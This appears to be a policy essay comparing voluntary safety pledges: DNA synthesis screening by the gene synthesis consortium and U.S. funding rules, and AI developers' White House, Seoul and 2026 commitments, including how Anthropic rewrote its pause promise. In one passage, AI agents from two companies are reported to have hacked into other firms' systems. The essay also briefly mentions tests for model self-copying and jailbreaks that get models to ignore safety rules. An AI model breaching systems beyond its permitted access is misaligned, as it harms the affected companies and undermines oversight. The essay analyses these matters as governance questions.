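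The verification text would take the modest step of creating another group, open to all members, to discuss verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned language about legally binding measures. At the UN in 2025, the United States invited other countries to join an American-led initiative to use AI to verify compliance with the convention, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

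The working group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether they should move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

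## DNA synthesis companies' voluntary screening of orders

Governments' declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention do not cover the companies that make DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories, but the same service could help someone make a dangerous virus. Since 2009 the largest suppliers have voluntarily screened orders and customers under a protocol written by their association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The consortium has grown from five members to 36 and has made its protocol stricter over time. Even so, major American suppliers now want Congress to make screening compulsory.

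### Why companies began to screen

In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), one DNA supplier, Blue Heron Biotech, had already agreed after the anthrax letters of 2001 to test software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens.

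Companies had legal and commercial reasons to screen orders. A 2004 US law made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and it defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared they could abet a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, and the story led to calls for regulation. It also showed companies that one supplier's mistake could damage all of them.

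That summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonize their security practices and lobby for sensible rules. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

A second group, five German companies, drafted a code of conduct under which human experts would examine worrying matches. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper, fully automated check of orders against a list of concerning sequences. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics thought the automated check was less effective than the screening many firms already did, and its backers had withdrawn it by September.

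In November 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the IGSC, whose protocol kept the human review. Eight days later the US government published draft guidance that officials had been working on since 2007. The founders already had their own rules when the government asked for comments, and in January 2010 they could say that the draft largely matched those rules.

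The protocol was probably shallow at first, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because many suppliers already screened orders in much the same way. That made it easy to join, and the threat of clumsier regulation gave companies a reason to join.

### How the consortium admits members and revises its rules

Members promise to compare every order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and with public sequence databases. They also check customers' identities, keep records for eight years, refuse and report suspicious orders, and comply with laws on dangerous pathogens and exports. When the software finds a match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, reject it or investigate the customer further.

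A company must show that it can screen orders before it joins, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that the consortium does not require retesting afterwards. The protocol's main requirements also do not include publishing regular accounts of screening. Outsiders therefore know that a company could screen when it joined, but not whether it still does. The consortium separates voting from non-voting members at $5 million in annual revenue, so the larger companies control the rules (Berman, 2026, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*).

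The companies have used their control over the protocol to add requirements. The second version, in 2017, called for yearly updates to the pathogen database and restricted sales of sequences from regulated pathogens to legitimate laboratories. The consortium extended its recommendations to more products in 2020 and issued a third version in 2024 to fit new US policy. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, by contrast, loosened its rules when members became uneasy. DNA suppliers had less to gain from loosening theirs, because American pathogen and export laws cover some sequences, and a supplier that ships these to an unauthorized customer may be liable whatever the protocol requires.

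The consortium's market share seems to have changed little. Its five founders made 80 percent of all synthesized genes in 2009, according to the trade publication GEN. Membership had reached 23 by 2022, and Berman puts it at 36 companies with about 80 percent of the global market. The two shares may not measure quite the same thing, but recruitment seems to have roughly kept pace with the industry's growth. Since 2022, the consortium has added a net 13 members, or about 14 percent of its 2022 membership per year, though a net figure doesn't show any departures.

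Some companies that have joined the consortium come from countries whose governments have no screening policy. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that two major Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, are members and attest that they screen orders, although China has issued no national guidance.

The consortium has no authority over the remaining fifth of the market. Suppliers outside it may still screen orders, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) says that some American companies and many foreign ones skip screening to save money. Berman writes that everyone's security also depends on whichever country regulates least, and that countries without rules can become safe havens. She cites a 2024 test in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that safeguards across the industry still had serious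 gaps.

Market share can therefore make coverage look better than it is. One goal of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, is for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The consortium already has about that share of sales, but the goal is based on the number of companies, so a small supplier counts as much as a large one.

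### What screening costs and who pays

A company that screens orders pays for software and for staff to investigate matches, and it loses revenue from the orders it refuses. It may also lose customers who want faster delivery and fewer questions, as *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) points out. The company bears these costs alone, but the whole industry benefits if screening prevents a disaster, including competitors that don't screen.

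As DNA gets cheaper to make, screening puts a company at a greater cost disadvantage. Suppose, for illustration, that an order costs $100 to make and $5 to screen. A company that screens has costs 5 percent higher than one that does not. If better machines cut the cost of making the order to $25 but screening still costs $5, the difference rises to 20 percent. The industry has moved in this direction. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, companies and other respondents said that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA, because synthesis had become cheaper while expert staff remained expensive.

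SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science now offer free screening software, which lowers part of this cost. A small supplier no longer has to build its own system, but someone still has to investigate the customer when the software flags an order.

Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want a legal mandate, because it would make their domestic competitors pay for screening too. Two American companies, Twist and Ginkgo, have endorsed bills to require screening. The banks faced a similar problem when competitors took the fossil fuel business they gave up, but many of the banks left their alliance. The cost of screening, which the Johns Hopkins center calls modest, is probably low enough to explain much of the difference. A DNA supplier that left the consortium would also still face legal trouble if it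 sold a regulated sequence to the wrong person.

Large suppliers might also want a mandate because it would burden small competitors more. Mehta and Hopkins favour legislation but warn that it could entrench established companies. To prevent this, they recommend public technical standards and a competitive market in screening services. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that uniform standards would support innovation and make it harder for companies to capture their regulators. The effect on competition depends largely on who writes the standard. New suppliers would have good reason to object if the government adopted a test designed around the largest companies' own systems.

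Another weakness of a national mandate is that buyers could turn to cheaper foreign suppliers that do not screen. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) suggests that governments could address this through research funding. If universities may use grant money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, foreign companies that do not screen lose those sales too. This condition rewards companies for following a voluntary standard without legally requiring them to.

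### The case for leaving screening voluntary

The officials who began work on US guidance in 2007 chose a voluntary approach because they expected the science to change and could update guidance more easily than a statute. The government also would not have to build a regulatory system. When the final guidance appeared in 2010, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, defended it as adaptable, cheap and easy for other countries to copy, and she opposed calls for stricter oversight. Other scholars doubted that cheap DNA had raised the danger much, since making a working pathogen also takes practical skill that is hard to learn from published instructions.

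Companies did largely cooperate. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that voluntary compliance with the guidance was pervasive.

Voluntary rules did not adapt especially fast. The US government promised regular reviews of its 2010 screening guidance, began one in 2018, let it lapse, restarted it in 2020 and published the replacement in October 2023. The consortium took eight years to produce the second version of its protocol. A law need not adapt more slowly, because Congress can require screening and leave the technical details to an agency. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security group, proposes that the Commerce Department write binding rules within a year of a law's passage and review them every two years.

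Gronvall testified in 2021 for a Maryland bill that would have set up a certification scheme for suppliers and fined those operating without a certificate. A state technology trade group opposed the bill, partly because the group wanted federal regulation instead of laws that varied by state, and the bill was withdrawn.

The voluntary approach spread a shared screening practice among companies willing to adopt it. But it offers no good way to deal with a supplier that saves money by refusing to screen, and refusing becomes more tempting as synthesis gets cheaper.

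### From guidance to a condition of funding

A US government advisory board recommended in 2006 that federally funded researchers should have to buy from suppliers that screen orders. The 2010 guidance included no such condition. The 2023 guidance covered more products and added resellers, research institutions and equipment makers, but was still voluntary. Britain issued similar guidance in October 2024, also without a means of enforcing it.

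President Biden's October 2023 order on AI finally led to a funding condition. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers would confirm their own compliance, which the advocacy group ARI blamed for dangerous gaps in screening in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). Biden's order had told other agencies to develop technical standards and stress tests, but they had not finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

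On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 August with no new policy, and the Arms Control Association complained in *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* that nobody could be sure which standards applied. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a replacement existed.

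The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Once it takes full effect in October 2027, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy from suppliers on a public list, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Those suppliers must use screening systems verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. They must also keep records for eight years, the period the consortium chose in 2009. The 2024 framework had required only three.

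| Measure | Who must comply | Who checks suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | Nobody |
| US framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Suppliers vouch for themselves |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Member states |
| US national policy, 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | NIST |

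The penalties are also much stronger. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Universities therefore have good reason to monitor their own purchasing.

The policy's reach is harder to estimate. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world purchases at 30 to 40 percent and cite an estimate that the federal government funds 75 percent of the country's life sciences research. If it funded the same share of American DNA purchases, the policy would directly cover between 23 and 30 percent of the world market. The true figure may well be lower, since drug companies buy a lot of DNA with their own money. But a supplier that upgrades its screening to keep its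 university customers may find it simplest to screen all orders.

A supplier with only private customers has little reason to join the list. The policy also depends on the White House and on NIST's budget, and a later president could withdraw it as Trump withdrew Biden's order. The consortium's protocol did not depend on either president's order, so its members' promises stayed in place during the 15-month delay.

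### Proposals for a legal mandate

The European Commission proposed the broadest mandate in December 2025. Its Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027.

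In the United States, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, introduced in 2023, was the first bill to propose mandatory standards, according to ARI (2026). It did not become law. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a new bill that would extend the screening requirement to privately funded orders. In June, scientists, former officials and the heads of major AI companies called for a mandate in an open letter, reported in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The AI executives support a mandate because they are concerned that their technology could help people design dangerous viruses, and making those viruses would still require physical DNA.

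A bipartisan bill is also before the House. After the White House issued its policy in November, NTI urged the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

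## AI companies' pledges to governments: Washington in 2023 and 2026, Seoul in 2024

The AI executives want Congress to make DNA screening compulsory, but their own companies' safety promises to governments began as voluntary. Leading developers have made three sets of promises. In 2023 they gave the Biden administration eight commitments on testing, security and openness. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, they agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks. In September 2026 six of them signed an accord with President Trump that calls for outside audits.

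| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Standing body | None | None | White House task force |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor each company hires |
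| Reporting | Public reports on major new models | A published framework | Reports to a committee of the company's board |

Unlike the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, none of the three pledges has a membership that companies can resign from. A company that loses interest can just do less, so most evidence of decay comes from what companies have published and when.

### Eight commitments without a deadline

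Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

Two of the commitments concerned product safety. Companies promised to red-team their models, which means having insiders and outsiders attack them to find dangerous abilities, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. Two more concerned security. Companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it, and to reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The other four, meant to earn public trust, covered labelling AI-generated content, reporting what models can and cannot do, studying harms to society, and applying AI to problems such as climate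 change and cancer.

The companies were to start at once and continue until regulation covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others already released, so a company behind the leaders could sign it without ever building a model it covered. When the second group joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

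Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the companies' commitments. Within days of the July 2023 announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta later joined. Members can share safety information through the forum, as they had promised to do, but it does not judge whether they keep their other commitments.

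### How 16 companies scored

The most thorough check was an academic paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and scored 16 companies on them. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators, including whether a company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

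The average score in the published version is 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent). On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The three indicators for this commitment covered cybersecurity, programmes to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight of the points awarded, out of a possible 48. Some of the zeros are weak evidence of how companies behaved, because a few signatories hardly develop models of their own, and Meta was then letting anyone download the weights of its main models for free.

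Early signatories scored higher. Six of the seven companies that joined in July 2023 took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent, while Apple joined last and scored lowest. Given the overall average, the other nine companies (the September 2023 group plus Inflection) could have averaged at most about 49 percent.

Early signatories may have scored higher for reasons other than taking the promise more seriously. The White House began with the largest AI developers, which already had safety teams and published a lot of research. They also had 17 months to act by the end of 2024, compared with five for Apple. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Two of the 30 indicators concern a forum for sharing information, so membership itself could earn points, though not enough to explain a gap of this size.

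### What public evidence can and cannot show

A score based on disclosure can be too high or too low. It is too low for a company that does the work without disclosing it, which can be sensible in security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. They defend the method by arguing that companies made the promises publicly and control what they disclose.

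The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so the score is too high for a company whose documents look better than its practice. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the pledge, describes a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. Under the study's rules, this report could not lower the score of OpenAI, the top-ranked company. Actual compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 52 percent.

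Vague wording makes it harder to tell whether companies have broken their pledges. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher whom Transformer interviewed, found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders to find flaws, but their programmes excluded "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He thought even a programme with large exclusions arguably complied. Failures were easier to spot where the text was specific. It mentioned testing whether models could copy themselves, and Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

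The scores also can't show how much the pledge changed what companies did, since OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, were already red-teaming models before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each item and what they changed because of the commitment. The report would still be the company's own account, but it would give outsiders a dated claim to check.

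### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul pledge followed this advice more closely because it specified a document and a date. The British government published the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, on 21 May 2024. Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

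The Seoul text repeated the White House list almost item by item as a set of current good practices. Its main addition was a pledge by each company to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework was the company's policy for testing its most capable models and managing severe risks from them. It was to explain how the company assessed risks, the threshold at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that threshold. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. Several developers later rewrote this pause commitment.

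Companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company set its own thresholds, much as each government sets its own target under the Paris Agreement. But the Seoul pledge had no secretariat or review, and it required no reports after February 2025.

### Who published a framework, and when

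Four more companies joined after the summit: Magic and Nvidia of the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax of China. The British government last updated its list three days before the deadline. The count below covers all 20 signatories, including those that published before they signed.

| Date | Signatories with a framework | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024, the day before the pledge | 3 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
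| End of 2024 | 5 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025, around the deadline | 11 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft) |
| End of March 2025 | 12 | Nvidia |

Of the 16 original signatories, ten had published something by around the deadline, or nine if xAI's draft does not count. By contrast, at most 8 percent of governments' climate plans, due the same day, were on time. Companies need fewer people's agreement than governments do, and their promise was easier to keep because they could satisfy much of it by writing down their existing practice.

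The timing still suggests that the pledge had some effect. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge required little of them. But six companies produced their first frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so within about a week of each other, which is hard to explain without a common deadline. The annual climate conference seems to have had a similar effect on governments' plans.

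The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, graded the original 16 companies and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six of those ten had published no framework, and about four, including Meta and xAI, had published incomplete ones. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The group judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. These grades come from an advocacy group, and no official body produced any to compare them with.

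xAI's draft illustrates how a company can meet a deadline without settling much. It applied to future models the company had not yet begun to develop, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date in May 2025 and released a finished framework in August.

### The signatories that stayed silent

Eight of the 20 signatories had no framework by the end of March 2025: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of them, such as IBM, had general documents on AI governance, so a more generous count would credit slightly more companies with a framework. The eight stayed on the British government's list, so they failed to meet the pledge but did not withdraw from it.

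Most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, two months before the company signed, and it was no longer trying to build the most capable models. Mistral is harder to excuse, because it was France's leading AI developer and the deadline it missed was tied to a summit in Paris. It did sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mid-2025. The code requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and give it to EU officials, but not always to publish it.

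No Chinese signatory had published one either. In December 2024, however, Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made safety commitments through a domestic industry association. These covered red-teaming, security teams and transparency but did not include publishing risk thresholds. DeepSeek and Alibaba never joined the Seoul pledge, so even full compliance with it would not have covered two of China's most important developers.

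A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest American developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Their continued publication of frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the Seoul pledge has lasted, though the pledge gave legislators a working example to copy.

### The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google already had a framework when it signed in Seoul, so the dispute over its compliance was about what it disclosed about one model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable system, without the model card that usually describes a model's safety tests. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Within days it opened the model to users of its free app. The card appeared in mid-April, and critics complained that the six-page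 document included little about dangerous capabilities.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous testing.

The Seoul text doesn't clearly settle the question, because it calls for public transparency about how a company assesses and manages risks but doesn't specify that a report must come out with each model or how detailed it should be. The 2023 White House pledge was more exact, since companies promised reports on all significant new public releases within its scope. Google was late by any ordinary reading of that promise. Its defence that the release was experimental is weak, because a company could keep that label while millions of people used the model and so avoid reporting indefinitely.

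OpenAI made a similar distinction that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Abbott and colleagues' point about precision applies to both cases. The companies interpreted their own commitments, and neither the British nor the South Korean government had taken on the power to overrule them.

### The four layers of the 2026 accord

By September 2026 the companies were under more pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and some developers were calling for a slower pace. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

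On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's "four layers of controls and audits":

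1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are supposed to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
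4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and oversees their work.

The outside audit is the main advance on the earlier pledges. The 2023 commitments included outside red-teaming, which tests a model, while an auditor under the accord tests the company's system for catching problems in all its models. However, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company decides to monitor only a small share of what its models do, an auditor could truthfully confirm that it monitors that share.

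The board committee will probably change some companies more than others. OpenAI has had an independent safety committee on its board since 2024, so it may need to do little. At Meta and Google, the founders control most shareholder votes and can decide who sits on the board, which limits how independent any committee can be. The auditors' reports go to that committee, so the public or a rival company may never learn of a bad one. In the simple model of cheating and detection, such an audit shortens the delay before others notice a breach only if the directors pass it on.

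Fewer companies have signed the 2026 accord than signed the earlier pledges. Of the 16 that made the 2023 commitments, only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed it, and all five also signed the Seoul pledge. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined both earlier pledges and scored among the top six in Wang and colleagues' study, have not signed, nor has any company from outside the United States.

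### The case for the accord and the case against it

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models, and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse them.

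Among the accord's supporters, Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but notes that it leaves other questions open.

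The best argument for voluntary pledges is that companies can make them quickly and legislators can then watch a policy in use before writing it into law. Several people made that case to Transformer about the 2023 commitments, and the Seoul frameworks support it to some extent, since California later required something similar. The 2026 accord also leaves room for Congress to turn its terms into law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts "White House voluntary commitments" among the existing building blocks of a national system.

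Critics doubt that the companies will restrain themselves while racing each other. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition will reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

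Avani Desai, the head of Schellman, a firm that sells audits of this kind, makes a narrower criticism. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by hiring a demanding evaluator with wide access, or by hiring the firm that designed its controls, giving it a narrow brief and publicizing a favourable result. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. Her firm would gain from such rules, but the problem she describes is real, and Wang and colleagues found much the same fault in the 2023 text.

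The record of the earlier pledges mostly supports the critics. Companies did reasonably well at publishing documents by a deadline, but poorly, or at least without visible evidence of success, at carrying out practices that nobody could see. The accord is mainly about practices. A threat of regulation could partly make up for this weakness, as the threat of quotas did for Japanese steel producers, but Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive". The threat may have grown since November, when Democrats won control of Congress.

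### A task force and the first deadlines

Trump soon gave the accord a task force, which the 2023 and Seoul pledges had lacked. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so its involvement might matter if a company made false public statements about its compliance. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted a charter in mid-October. The group also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

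This gives the accord a body with rules and meetings, though the president can dissolve it at will. It is also not especially open. The White House had already declined to publish a separate voluntary framework for testing models before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in August in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

The accord contained no dates. The task force met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The White House then announced the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

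| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance with the accord | End of January 2027 |

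The deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can at least see whether a company names an auditor and announces a plan on time. None of the deadlines had arrived by 6 December, so there was no compliance record to assess.

The wording is softer on the most important commitments. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet. Companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish an assessment or for the company to release it, so a company could meet every deadline on the list before an auditor had tested any of its controls.

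## How AI companies rewrote their promises to pause

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic had made a similar pause commitment in September 2023, in the first frontier safety framework from any company, but dropped the commitment in February 2026. By that summer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs too. All four still publish frameworks, and Anthropic now reports on risk in more detail than before, so a count of participants or documents would not show that the companies had weakened the text.

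### The 2023 promise and its escape clause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, known as AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic could not put the next level's protections in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes the company describing the policy as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place.

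In 2023, Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to regulate.

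From then on, one careless rival would release Anthropic from its promise. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund criticize the company for not correcting that belief.

Version 2.0 loosened other requirements too. The first version had called for tests of dangerous capabilities every three months, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one round finished three days late. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, which the company said would prevent rushed work. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified, a requirement that Version 2.0 dropped. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models much less safe.

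In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that third-level security had to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Each of these changes had a technical justification, and some may have improved the policy, but a company that can amend a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient will seldom have to break it.

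Still, the old policy required Anthropic to build filters against chemical and biological misuse, and to make its model weights harder to steal, before it released Opus 4. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has stressed how much effort these safeguards took.

### What version 3.0 changed

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

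| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay promised in two competitive situations |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own standards | Anthropic starts from lower standards and may raise them |
| Protecting model weights from state hackers | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
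| Safeguards against simpler chemical and biological weapons | Third-level protections | The same, whatever rivals do |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A similar case recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Overall Risk Reports every three to six months |
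| Outside checks | A review of procedure about once a year | The same, plus outside review of some Risk Reports |

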